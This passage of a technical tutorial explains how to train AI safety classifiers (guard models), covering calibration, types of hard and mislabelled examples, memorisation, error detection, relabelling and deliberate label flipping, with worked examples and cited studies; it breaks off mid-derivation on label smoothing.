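# Flipping labels and re-weighting hard examples when training safety classifiers

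## What a safety classifier learns from a label, and why some examples are hard

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, labels text going into or coming out of an AI system as safe or unsafe. Developers usually build one by training an existing language model further on labeled prompts and responses. The classifier learns most of these examples easily. The hard ones are those it still gets wrong after several passes over the data, or gets right on one pass and wrong on the next.

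Two training techniques are meant to help with these hard examples. Label flipping deliberately inverts a small share of the training labels to keep the classifier from memorising borderline cases. Re-weighting gives more weight to examples that the classifier keeps getting wrong, with different weights for missed harms and false alarms. Developers of several guard models have used some form of re-weighting, but most of the evidence on deliberate flips comes from other kinds of classifier. The effect of either technique on an example depends on why the example is hard and how much a single label can change the model.

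### From text to a score

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, distinguish prompt classification, where the guard sees only the user's input, from response classification, where it also sees the model's answer. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard for prompt classification, which lets an application block, log or reroute a request before the main model generates anything. Speed matters more in response classification, because the user is already waiting. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built a guard that re-scores the answer after every sentence and cuts it off once the score passes a set level.

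*Shieldstral* (2026) shows how such a score typically comes about. The guard receives a yes/no question (does this content promote violence?) together with the text, and computes a logit, an unnormalised score, for each of the words "yes" and "no". With "yes" meaning unsafe, the probability of "unsafe" is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}.$$

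The score depends only on the difference z. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 3 gives about 0.95. Guards commonly compute the score from label words, but some work differently. For example, LLaDA-Guard, the model in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), compares how well each label accounts for the text being judged.

### How hard one label pulls

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss. For a safe/unsafe decision the standard loss is binary cross-entropy. With y = 1 for an example labelled unsafe and y = 0 for one labelled safe,

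$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

The derivative of L with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplied together, they leave something very simple:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - y.$$

The pull of an example on the logit is the score minus the label. For three prompts that all carry the label "unsafe":

| Score | Loss | Gradient (score minus label) |
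|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | −0.95 |

Training moves against the gradient, so all three push the score up, but the last pushes nineteen times as hard as the first. If 50 of 1,000 such prompts have a score of 0.05 and the other 950 have a score of 0.95, the two groups push equally hard in total. Cross-entropy therefore gives hard examples more influence even without re-weighting. The effect on each parameter also depends on how the logit responds to that parameter, but the label enters only through p − y. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) shows this for neural networks in general.

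Careful annotators disagree about some inputs. For such an input, the true unsafe rate, η, is the share of them who would label it "unsafe". If the training set held many copies of the input, each labelled by a different annotator, the average gradient would be p − η, and training would settle at a score of η, which is the score we want. Real training sets mostly hold one copy with one label. The gradient is then p − 1 if the label is "unsafe" or p if it is "safe", and it reaches zero only when the score reaches the label.

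### Errors, thresholds and calibration

A system that acts on a score treats an input as unsafe when the score is above a threshold, which is 0.5 for Shieldstral. An unsafe input that passes is a false negative, and a safe input that the system flags is a false positive. The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model misses 9.5% of unsafe prompts and flags 4.3% of safe ones, averaged over seven benchmarks. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. HaloGuard's developers set a separate threshold for each category of harm, favouring recall (the share of unsafe inputs that the guard flags) where the risk is high. Training with plain cross-entropy weights both kinds of error equally, so it corrects an unsafe prompt scored 0.05 as strongly as a safe prompt scored 0.95.

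Any guard can raise its recall by flagging more inputs, so a fair comparison fixes the false-positive rate first. The tester finds the threshold that flags, say, 1% of safe inputs and measures recall there. Even a small false-positive rate matters because most traffic is harmless. Suppose a guard handles a million requests a day, of which one in a thousand is unsafe. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 900 unsafe requests and 9,990 safe ones. A stricter threshold helps only if the scores are spread out. When nearly every score is 0.001 or 0.999, most thresholds flag almost the same inputs. Na uses a scoring method that allows intermediate values.

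Calibration is a separate property: agreement between scores and frequencies. Of the inputs that a well-calibrated guard scores at 0.7, about 70% are unsafe. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N inputs into M bins by score and compares, within each bin, the share that is truly unsafe ($u_m$) with the average score ($\bar p_m$):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,u_m - \bar p_m\,\right|,$$

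where $n_m$ is the number of inputs in bin m. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared gap between score and label, $(p_i - y_i)^2$, over all inputs. The two can disagree. On a balanced test set, a guard that answers 0.5 every time has a perfect ECE of zero and a poor Brier score of 0.25, since it separates nothing. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector for language models, gives a real case: a correction applied to the scores after training cut ECE from 0.0081 to 0.0016 but moved the Brier score only from 0.0158 to 0.0153. *ProbGuard* (2026) reports both measures too, with an estimated probability of harm in place of the 0-or-1 label.

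Many papers compute ECE on the guard's confidence in whichever label it chose, which can hide errors that matter here. For example, if half the inputs score 0.9 and 80% of them are unsafe, while the other half score 0.1 and none are unsafe, the guard's confidence is always 90% and its overall accuracy is also 90%. This version of ECE is therefore zero, even though the scores in both groups are 0.1 too high.

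The guard models of 2024 were poorly calibrated, even when calibration was measured by confidence. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks, and the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. Several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. On prompts written to get round safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, so good accuracy doesn't guarantee reliable confidence scores.

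### Four reasons an example can be hard

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) sorts hard examples in machine learning into mislabelled ones, ones from outside the data's normal range, and rare but valid ones. Safety text needs a slightly different list because safety policies leave room for dispute and users sometimes hide what they are asking for. Four invented examples, each a prompt whose classifier score is far from its label, illustrate the categories.

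Suppose an annotator labels the request "How do I get into my ex's email? We shared the account for years." as "unsafe". Another annotator might well have chosen "safe", because the policy is ambiguous. Such disagreements are common. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of language models acting as annotators gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. In *BabelSafe* (2026), individual human annotators agreed with the dataset's labels on 88.1% of ordinary seed queries, but on only 72.6% of responses that the developers had designed to fall near the policy boundary. More training on one annotator's answer doesn't resolve the ambiguity. A clearer policy might, but if people disagree because they hold different values, someone has to decide whose view to use. Another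 option is to label the uncertainty, as the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) does with a third label, "controversial", which operators can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The largest model's F1 on the ToxicChat benchmark is 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode, while on the Aegis benchmark it is 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode, because the two benchmarks use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

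The question "What temperature kills yeast?" is also labelled "unsafe", but this label is wrong, perhaps because a labelling model reacted to "kills". The remedy is to correct the label or drop the example. *Shieldstral* reports that many public safety datasets contain such errors, and its developers removed samples whose labels a second language model rejected. Test sets contain them too. When HaloGuard's developers reviewed their guard's remaining failures, most of the apparent missed harms were mistakes in the benchmark. Some errors are systematic. For example, Oesterling and colleagues found human annotators who marked a harmless reply as unsafe because the user's question was harmful, although their task was to judge only the reply.

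The question "Where do I place the captive bolt on a horned ram?" is correctly labeled "safe", since a captive bolt is a device for stunning livestock before slaughter. Few annotators who know the term would dispute the label, but the training set may contain nothing else like it. This example is valuable, and the training set needs more like it. An example's rarity depends more on the training data than on how common it is in the world. HaloGuard's developers saw near-certain "unsafe" scores on the Chinese for "the weather is nice today", which they traced to unbalanced multilingual data. Their fix was to include both safe and unsafe examples in every language.

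Some examples are hard because the classifier lacks the ability to interpret them. "Jevgr n guerng gb zl arvtuobhe." is a request to write a threat to a neighbour, with each letter shifted thirteen places. The label "unsafe" is correct, but a small classifier may be unable to decode the text. Repeating the example in training teaches it only that string. A decoding step before the classifier, a larger model or systematic training on encoded text would address the weakness. Limits of ability can also show in plain English. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports a classifier that gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a 0.02 probability of being unsafe, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations.", a probability of 0.59.

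All four prompts look alike during training because each has a large gap between score and label. A filter that discards examples based on such signs of difficulty will therefore remove good examples as well as bad ones, as *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) points out.

### Memorisation

A model memorises a label when it fits that label only because the example was in the training set. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, made the idea precise by comparing training with and without the example. In the notation of Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, slightly simplified, the memorisation score of an example (x, y) in a training set D is

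$$\text{mem}(x,y) = \Pr_{f \text{ trained on } D}[f(x)=y] \; - \; \Pr_{f \text{ trained on } D \setminus (x,y)}[f(x)=y].$$

A plainly unsafe prompt with hundreds of similar prompts in the data scores about 0, because the model gets it right whether or not it was trained on that prompt. The email prompt might score 0.5, meaning the model always predicts its label when trained on it but only half the time otherwise. The mislabelled yeast question would score close to 1.

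Large models can memorise wrong labels. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which neural networks perfectly fitted randomly assigned labels, which had no general pattern to learn. Liu, Razavian and colleagues trained a network on an image dataset in which they had randomised 40% of the labels. At first the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, but later it reproduced the wrong labels. This happens because p − y is close to zero for the clean examples once the model fits them, so most of the remaining gradient comes from examples where the model's prediction still disagrees with the label.

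The mechanism is the same for an ambiguous prompt. Its wording contains a combination of features that no other example shares, and a model with billions of parameters has many ways to raise that prompt's score while barely changing the others. Training finds one of them because it keeps pushing the score up until it reaches the label. The model ends up scoring the email question 0.99 but is no better at judging the next dispute over a shared account. If close paraphrases also score 0.99, calibration gets worse too.

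Preventing all memorisation would be a mistake, though. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) found that image classifiers memorise outliers and wrong labels, but also rare examples that markedly improve accuracy on similar test images. The ram question may be one of these useful rare examples. The memorisation score does not distinguish them from the other memorised examples. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, notes that telling a useful rare sample from a useless or mislabelled one requires measuring its effect on other inputs.

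### Opposite effects on the same gradient

Flipping and re-weighting both act on p − y, with opposing effects. Flipping a label from time to time during training puts its average between 0 and 1, so the pull fades before the score reaches 0 or 1. This limits how hard the model fits individual labels. A weight above 1 multiplies the pull, which moves the score towards its label faster and makes the model fit that example harder.

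Flipping labels helps with the email prompt because it limits the classifier's confidence, whereas extra weight would make the classifier more falsely certain. For the ram question, extra weight helps and flipping hurts, because the label is right and the model has only one chance to learn from it. The yeast question has the wrong label, so extra weight would amplify the error, and a flip rate of a few per cent would usually leave the label uncorrected. Neither technique teaches the classifier to decode the scrambled threat.

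## Finding the hard examples and separating them from wrong labels

Before developers weight any examples, they have to separate useful hard examples, such as the ram question, from label errors, such as the yeast question. They usually collect every training example that is hard for the classifier, then look for wrong labels among them. Software can do most of the collecting, but finding the wrong labels requires people, or at least a better model.

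### Four ways to find hard examples

A guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict can reach different verdicts on the same text. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used these differences to find hard examples. It trained a guard on about 127,000 examples with written reasoning, then sampled several outputs for each one at a high temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. An example counted as hard if some verdicts matched the label and others did not. Three more guards, trained on different subsets of the data, contributed further hard examples. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sampled three outputs per example and counted the correct ones. An example was classed as mastered if all three were correct, unstable if one or two were, and a persistent failure if none were.

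These definitions treat label errors differently. A capable guard classifies the yeast question as safe every time, so GuardReasoner's rule skips it because the verdicts don't vary, while DT-Guard's rule counts it as a persistent failure. GuardReasoner's rule also skips real blind spots such as the scrambled threat. With only three samples, an example that the guard gets right half the time will still be wrong all three times in one case out of eight. A guard that computes a score directly gains nothing from sampling, because a score of 0.7 already means that about 70% of sampled verdicts would be "unsafe".

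Ranking by loss works with any classifier. The developer trains the model and sorts the training examples by their cross-entropy loss. The ranking gets worse as the model memorises wrong labels, because their loss falls. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on images with human labels, about 40% of them wrong. It used AUC, the chance that a random wrong label has a higher loss than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.98 after two epochs and 0.76 after forty. In nine experiments on text with a similar share of wrong labels, it averaged only 0.56 at the end of training. It is therefore better to rank by the loss from the first epochs. *CTRL* (Yue and Jha, 2022) instead clusters examples by their whole loss curves, because the loss on wrong labels starts to fall later. It clusters each class separately,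 since some classes take longer to learn.

Another option is to track the classifier's confidence in each label over the epochs. The method in *Dataset Cartography* (2020) reduces this history to two numbers. If $p_e$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's label after epoch e, then over E epochs

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \text{variability} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e - \text{confidence}\right)^2}.$$

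Invented figures for the four prompts of the previous section show what the numbers can and cannot separate:

| Prompt | Label | Probability of the label, epochs 1–4 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captive bolt and ram | safe | 0.10, 0.40, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Ex's email | unsafe | 0.30, 0.70, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Yeast | unsafe (wrong) | 0.06, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
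| Scrambled threat | unsafe | 0.08, 0.06, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Low confidence with low variability is the usual sign of a label error. The yeast question has both, but so does the scrambled threat, which is labeled correctly. The ram question and the email question both have high variability, though the model learns the first late and never settles on a prediction for the second.

The remaining method avoids the effects of memorisation by training a model on half of the data, using it to score the other half, and then swapping the halves. Confident learning, a widely used version, splits the data into more parts and sets a threshold for each class. If prompts labelled "unsafe" have an average held-out "unsafe" score of 0.8, a prompt labelled "safe" counts as a suspected error only when its "unsafe" score exceeds 0.8.

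Splitting safety data in half causes two problems. Paraphrases and translations of a prompt have to stay in the same half, or the model will in effect have been trained on the example it is classifying. Rare examples are harder to deal with. A model that wasn't trained on the ram question may well classify it as unsafe, and this looks the same as when a model's prediction disagrees with a wrong label.

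### How many apparent errors are label errors

Suppose 3% of 100,000 training examples have wrong labels, and a held-out model predicts the true class 95% of the time.

| | Examples | Model disagrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 97,000 | 4,850 |
| Wrong label | 3,000 | 2,850 |
| Total | 100,000 | 7,700 |

Of the 7,700 apparent errors, 2,850 are label errors, or 37%. Tripling the weight of every apparent error would raise the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 3% to about 7.5%. With r for the share of wrong labels and a for the model's accuracy, the proportion of label errors among apparent errors is

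$$\frac{ra}{ra + (1-r)(1-a)}.$$

This proportion is larger for a better model. At 98% accuracy it is 60%, because the model makes fewer mistakes of its own but its predictions differ from nearly every wrong label.

The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on both groups, but wrong labels probably cluster on confusing texts, where the model does worse. If the model recognised the true class of only 70% of the mislabelled examples, label errors would make up 30% of the apparent errors.

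The direction of the label errors matters even more for a developer who wants to weight missed harms above false alarms. Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 prompts are truly unsafe, and that all 3,000 label errors are safe prompts marked "unsafe". The model then appears to miss 3,850 harms, but 2,850 of these (74%) are label errors. It also appears to raise 3,850 false alarms, all of them real. A higher weight for missed harms would therefore fall mostly on wrong labels. This lopsided pattern occurred in the training data for *Protect* (2025), a guard for business applications. A teacher model changed about 21% of the original labels, mainly by clearing items that had wrongly been labelled "failed". The teacher also makes mistakes, so 21% is the rate at which it disagreed with the original labels, not their error rate.

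In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) checked 3,107 apparent errors by a response guard against the guard's written policy. They judged 66.6% to be genuine errors and attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to policy differences, with some counted in two groups. About a third of the apparent errors were therefore not simply the model's mistakes, but most of the examples came from benchmarks, whose labels may be better or worse than those of a training set.

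### Removing suspected errors

Deleting the suspects is cheap, but the results are mixed. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, tried confident learning on three Russian text datasets, none of them about safety. They removed the examples it flagged, retrained the classifier and compared the result with random removal of as many examples:

| Task | Training examples | Removed | F1 before | F1 after | F1 after random removal |
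|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 49,123 | 3.75% | 0.9353 | 0.9320 | 0.9325 |
| Acceptable grammar and meaning | 8,524 | 18.38% | 0.6635 | 0.6262 | 0.6096 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 2,337 | 35.47% | 0.6444 | 0.6578 | 0.5230 |

Confident learning chose examples to remove better than chance on the two smaller datasets, but the classifier improved only on the smallest. A filter based on confidence over ten epochs removed less of that dataset and left F1 almost unchanged. On the grammar task, 82% of the examples that confident learning removed belonged to the rarer class, "unacceptable". A safety filter that did the same could delete much of the unsafe data, so developers should count removals by class.

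Li, Fan and colleagues had far better results on images, where removing flagged examples raised accuracy by 11.6 points on average. Between about 5% and 60% of their labels were wrong, and with so many errors even an imprecise filter can help a lot. When only 3% of labels are wrong, the loss of good examples can easily outweigh the benefit.

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, a study from Apple, cleaned safety data directly. They wanted a natural cut-off in the losses instead of an arbitrary one, so they subtracted an entropy term from the cross-entropy $L_n$ of each example:

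$$J = L_n - H(L), \qquad H(L) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n \log p_n.$$

The paper leaves $p_n$ undefined, but it is presumably the example's share of the total loss in a batch of N. Ilin and colleagues train until the loss converges and then plot a histogram of the losses of all training examples. On WildGuard's training set, the histogram had three separate peaks. They interpret two as the safe and unsafe classes and the third, with the highest losses, as anomalies, which they delete. Training with plain cross-entropy produced no such gap. They argue that the term should produce bell-shaped groups because a Gaussian has the greatest entropy for given parameters. This argument is loose, since a set of shares has the greatest entropy when all the shares are equal. The histogram is the main support for the method, and they do not report how many labels in the third peak were wrong.

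They then trained a classifier with 300 million parameters on the original and the cleaned data. AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises performance over all thresholds:

| Benchmark | F1 before | F1 after | AUPR before | AUPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.702 | 0.694 |
| ToxicChat | 0.492 | 0.589 | 0.442 | 0.434 |
| HarmBench | 0.846 | 0.988 | 1 | 1 |
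| WildGuard | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.899 | 0.931 |

F1 rose on all four benchmarks, but AUPR rose only on WildGuard, so only WildGuard provides evidence that the classifier got better at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones. On ToxicChat, F1 gained almost 10 points while AUPR fell slightly. The classifier's scores probably moved relative to the threshold, and the developers might have got a similar gain by moving the threshold itself. HarmBench contains only unsafe prompts, so precision and AUPR are automatically 1. Its F1 scores correspond to a rise in recall from 73% to 98%, but a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. The comparison also has no control with random removal.

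A different filter in the same study kept only synthetic prompts whose embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) were very similar to those of real prompts. Compared with training on a million unfiltered prompts, this raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77 and AUPR from 0.56 to 0.79.

Ilin and colleagues used a simpler rule to choose data for a model that would generate new hard prompts. They ranked examples by a small classifier's loss, dropped the top 20% as likely outliers, and kept those of the rest whose loss was above the dataset's average. They describe the 20% as a heuristic, and its effect depends heavily on the classifier's error rate. In the worked example above, the classifier disagrees with 7.7% of labels. Those examples have the highest losses, so the rule would discard all of them and keep only prompts that the classifier already gets right. If it disagreed with 30%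 of labels, a third of its errors would remain after the top 20% were dropped. The cut-off should therefore depend on the classifier and the data.

### Relabelling a model's own errors

Relabelling keeps the text and corrects the label. Liu, Gao and colleagues tried it on GuardReasoner's test results. They sampled cases where the 8-billion-parameter model disagreed with the benchmark label, had three people label them again and took the majority answer as correct. They then scored the same predictions against the new labels:

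| Task | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 81.09 | 89.92 |
| Harmful responses | 81.22 | 86.98 |
| Refusals | 89.96 | 96.05 |
| Average | 84.09 | 90.98 |

The model had not changed, so the difference of almost 7 points comes entirely from the labels. For many of the model's apparent errors, at least two of the three annotators agreed with its prediction. This is good evidence that someone should inspect apparent errors before training on them.

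It is weaker evidence that the model's true F1 is 90.98, because the annotators saw only cases that counted against the model, so a new label could only raise its score. Nobody checked the labels the model agreed with. GuardReasoner's training data included the training sets of several of the benchmarks, and a model trained on a dataset can pick up its labelling mistakes. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 test labels are wrong, and that the model repeats half of those mistakes but gets 95% of the correctly labelled examples right. Its true accuracy is 93.65%. If annotators fix only the wrong labels that the model disagrees with, its measured accuracy is 95.15%.

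Liu, Gao and colleagues also meant the experiment to show that GuardReasoner's explanations help annotators. If the annotators read the explanations, this may have biased them towards the model's verdict. The experiment can't show which guard is best, because the researchers did not rescore the competing guards on the corrected labels. A fairer audit would mix apparent errors with a random sample of apparent successes and hide both the original label and the model's verdict from annotators.

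Correcting training labels does not always raise scores either. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small safety classifiers on labels from a larger guard model. The guard had marked some prompts as safe even though they came from two collections that contain only harmful prompts. For those prompts, they consulted a second guard, then a label derived from the source dataset, and dropped the prompt if neither settled the label. They also added a missing privacy label to 1,711 examples. In a test on one small model with a single random seed, F1 on the main benchmark was 0.422 with the corrections and 0.443 without them. On adversarial prompts, it was 0.534 with the corrections and 0.521 without them. Both differences are within the noise. The corrections affected under 3% of the training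 data, so a large effect would have been surprising.

### A label for disputed examples

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the Qwen team automatically found examples for its third label, "controversial". They split the training data into halves, A and B. On half A they trained a strict model and a loose model, using different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, and ran both on half B. They gave each example the label the two models agreed on, or labelled it controversial if the models disagreed. The team then repeated the process with the halves swapped, and afterwards used a larger model to reduce the remaining labelling errors.

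The report's account of the ratios contradicts itself. It first states that doubling the proportion of safe examples made the model more permissive, but then describes a strict model, trained with extra safe examples, that tends to answer "unsafe", and a loose model, trained with extra unsafe examples, that tends to answer "safe". The first statement is more plausible because, in a calibrated model, doubling the safe examples halves the odds of "unsafe", so a score of 0.5 drops to 0.33. The descriptions of the strict and loose models are probably swapped. The method works either way, since it depends only on the two models disagreeing, but anyone who copies it should check which model flags more examples as unsafe.

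By the same arithmetic, if one model trains on twice as many safe examples and the other on twice as many unsafe ones, they disagree about inputs that an ordinary model would score between 1/3 and 2/3, and these inputs are labeled controversial. The team tuned its actual ratios on a validation set. A middling score can mean that annotators disagree, but also that the model doesn't understand the text, so people have to confirm whether an example labeled controversial is actually disputed.

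### Deliberately mislabelled probes

All of these methods need a cut-off, and one way to find it is to plant errors. The developer gives some reliable examples the wrong label, trains a diagnostic model and checks how it scores them. Real examples with similar scores are probably mislabelled too. *Dataset Cartography* flipped the labels of examples that were easy for the model, and *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) set a threshold by adding artificial samples that imitate mislabelled data.

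Hao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events*, applied the idea to about 100,000 recordings of cars braking automatically in an emergency. Most recordings show justified braking, and a few show braking that was late or unnecessary. Experts had labelled the rare cases carefully, but about 1% of the "justified" labels were wrong. The method has four steps:

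1. Take some of the rare events and label them "justified". These are the probes.
2. Train a first model on the data. After each epoch e, compute the hardness of every example, which is 1 minus the probability of its label, and smooth it: $H^{(e)} = 0.95\,H^{(e-1)} + 0.05\,(1-p^{(e)})$.
3. Set the cut-off at the mean hardness of the probes plus one standard deviation.
4. Discard "justified" events above the cut-off, and train the final models on the remaining data with all the genuine rare events.

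The smoothing keeps information from before the model memorised the errors. If the average starts from the first epoch's value, that epoch still contributes about 20% after 32 epochs, while the last epoch contributes only 5%. In a test with 50 borderline and 50 mislabelled events, smoothing cut the overlap between the two groups from 0.305 to 0.050. The filter removed about 0.75% of "justified" events. At 90% recall, precision rose from 56.5% to 60.1% for late braking and from 55.3% to 59.7% for unnecessary braking. Hao and colleagues do not report how many of the discarded events were really mislabelled, but the gains suggest that those events did more harm than good in training.

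Unlike flipping as a training technique, this method uses the wrong labels only to calibrate a filter, and the final models never train on them. The guards described above did not use such probes, but the method should work for them too. A developer could flip a few hundred labels that several annotators had confirmed, and set separate cut-offs for "safe" and "unsafe", since the two classes can have different loss curves. Probes made from clear-cut prompts would reveal obvious errors like the label on the yeast question, but would be less useful for disputed prompts, which behave differently in training.

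### Choosing what to do with each example

DT-Guard's developers combined several of these remedies. They had a large language model label each example again and kept the examples whose new label matched the old one. The model labelled the rest three more times. If all three answers supported the new label, an expert either confirmed the change or removed the example. If the answers differed, the developers marked the example "borderline". The first check is the weak point because it misses any error that the labelling model shares with the original dataset. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a stricter test, which accepts a label at once only if three models from different companies agree on it and on the type of harm. This reduces the influence of any single model, though the three may still share mistakes.

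The same approach works for deciding which examples to weight. At least three people who know the policy review each hard example, without seeing its label or the model's verdict:

| Result of the review | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers agree on the opposite label | Relabel it | Yeast |
| Reviewers disagree after discussing the policy | Give it a third label, or use the share of "unsafe" votes as the target; add no weight | Ex's email |
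| Reviewers cannot judge the text | Drop it | A prompt cut off in mid-sentence |
| Reviewers agree with the existing label | Keep it and consider extra weight | Captive bolt and ram |

The scrambled threat also passes the review, but it should keep its ordinary weight until the classifier can decode such text. If there are too many hard examples to review, the developer can drop those beyond the probes' cut-off and leave the rest at ordinary weight. Reviewers should also check a small random sample of the other examples, because some wrong labels don't show up as apparent errors. In the worked example, the model's predictions match 150 wrong labels, so searching its apparent errors will not find them.

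Relabelling many examples in one direction is also risky. When Lenin and colleagues changed 19,033 borderline responses to "safe", the false-positive rate halved but recall fell by 17 points, because the guard had started classifying whole topics as safe. In their later training data, they paired every safe response with an unsafe response to the same prompt.

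## How to inject flipped labels, and what they do to the loss

Flipping is meant for disputed prompts like the email question, where ordinary training pushes the score all the way to one annotator's label. It needs only a few extra lines of code, but some versions keep the score from going that far, while others give the classifier more wrong labels to memorise.

### The procedure

Training works through the data in small groups of examples called mini-batches and adjusts the model's parameters after each one. The flips happen just before the loss is computed:

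```
rate[safe], rate[unsafe]  = flip rates for the two classes
may_flip(example)         = rule for which examples can be flipped

for each epoch:
    for each mini-batch:
        for each example in the mini-batch:
            target = stored label
            if may_flip(example) and random() < rate[stored label]:
                target = the opposite label
        compute the loss of the scores against the targets
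        update the parameters
```

With fresh flips, the developer randomly chooses which labels to flip again in each epoch and leaves the stored labels unchanged, so an example flipped in one epoch will probably have its original label in the next. With fixed flips, the developer draws once, before the first epoch, and trains on the altered data throughout. Flips are symmetric if both classes have the same flip rate ε, and one-sided if one class's rate is set to zero.

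Validation and test labels should not be flipped, or even a perfect classifier would appear to make mistakes. Flipping is better suited to guards that output a label directly than to guards that reason first. In GuardReasoner's training data, for example, a flipped label would contradict the reasoning written before it.

### DisturbLabel

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *DisturbLabel*, introduced the method for image classifiers. In each mini-batch, every example had a probability α of receiving a new label, drawn at random from all C classes. The draw could return the correct label, so the share of wrong labels was

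$$\varepsilon = \alpha\,\frac{C-1}{C}.$$

An α of 20% makes 18% of the labels wrong with ten classes, but 10% with two. If you copy a value of α from this paper into a safe/unsafe classifier, the fraction of wrong labels, ε, will be only half of α.

Xie and colleagues compared the method with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training. These are the test error rates, in per cent, for a small network called LeNet without data augmentation:

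| Dataset | Plain training | Dropout | DisturbLabel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.93 | 3.65 | 3.69 | 3.61 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 classes) | 22.50 | 19.42 | 20.26 | 19.18 |
| CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 classes) | 56.72 | 49.08 | 51.83 | 48.72 |

Xie and colleagues used an α of 20% on the digits and 10% on the photos, and halved it when they added dropout. DisturbLabel beat plain training on all four datasets, but dropout did better on three of them. The gains were larger with less data. With 600 MNIST images instead of 60,000, DisturbLabel cut the error from 10.92% to 6.38%. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, an α of 5% cut the error only from 43.1% to 42.8%. They had also reduced the dropout rate for that run.

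Early work interpreted random label flipping as an implicit ensemble. Each mini-batch comes from a different, randomly mislabelled copy of the dataset, so training resembles averaging many networks that share their weights. Later research mostly studied two more specific effects: that of the average of the flipped labels and that of the randomness of the draws.

### The average effect is label smoothing

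Cross-entropy is linear in the label, which makes the average easy to compute. An example with label y keeps it with probability 1 − ε and gets the opposite label with probability ε. The expected loss is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = -\left[\,\tilde y \log p + (1-\tilde y)\log(1-p)\,\right], \qquad \tilde y = (1-\varepsilon)\,y + \varepsilon\,(1-y).$$

This is ordinary cross-entropy with a target of 1 − ε for "unsafe" and ε for "safe". Training directly on these targets is called label smoothing and needs no random draws. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) points out that flipping and smoothing have the same expected labels, and *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) describes DisturbLabel as "label dropout" and smoothing as its averaged version. The smoothing setting is usually defined like α, so with two classes a setting of 0.1 corresponds to a flip rate of 5%.

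The average gradient is now the score minus the softened target. With 5% flips, the email prompt's score settles at 0.95, where the logit is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Under plain training the logit would keep growing. But if annotators are evenly split on the prompt, its score should be 0.5, so 0.95 is still far too confident.

The formula also gives the ideal score for an input that has many copies in the data, each labelled by a different annotator. If a share η of the original labels are "unsafe", the share after flipping is

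$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\eta + \varepsilon\,(1-\eta) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\eta.$$

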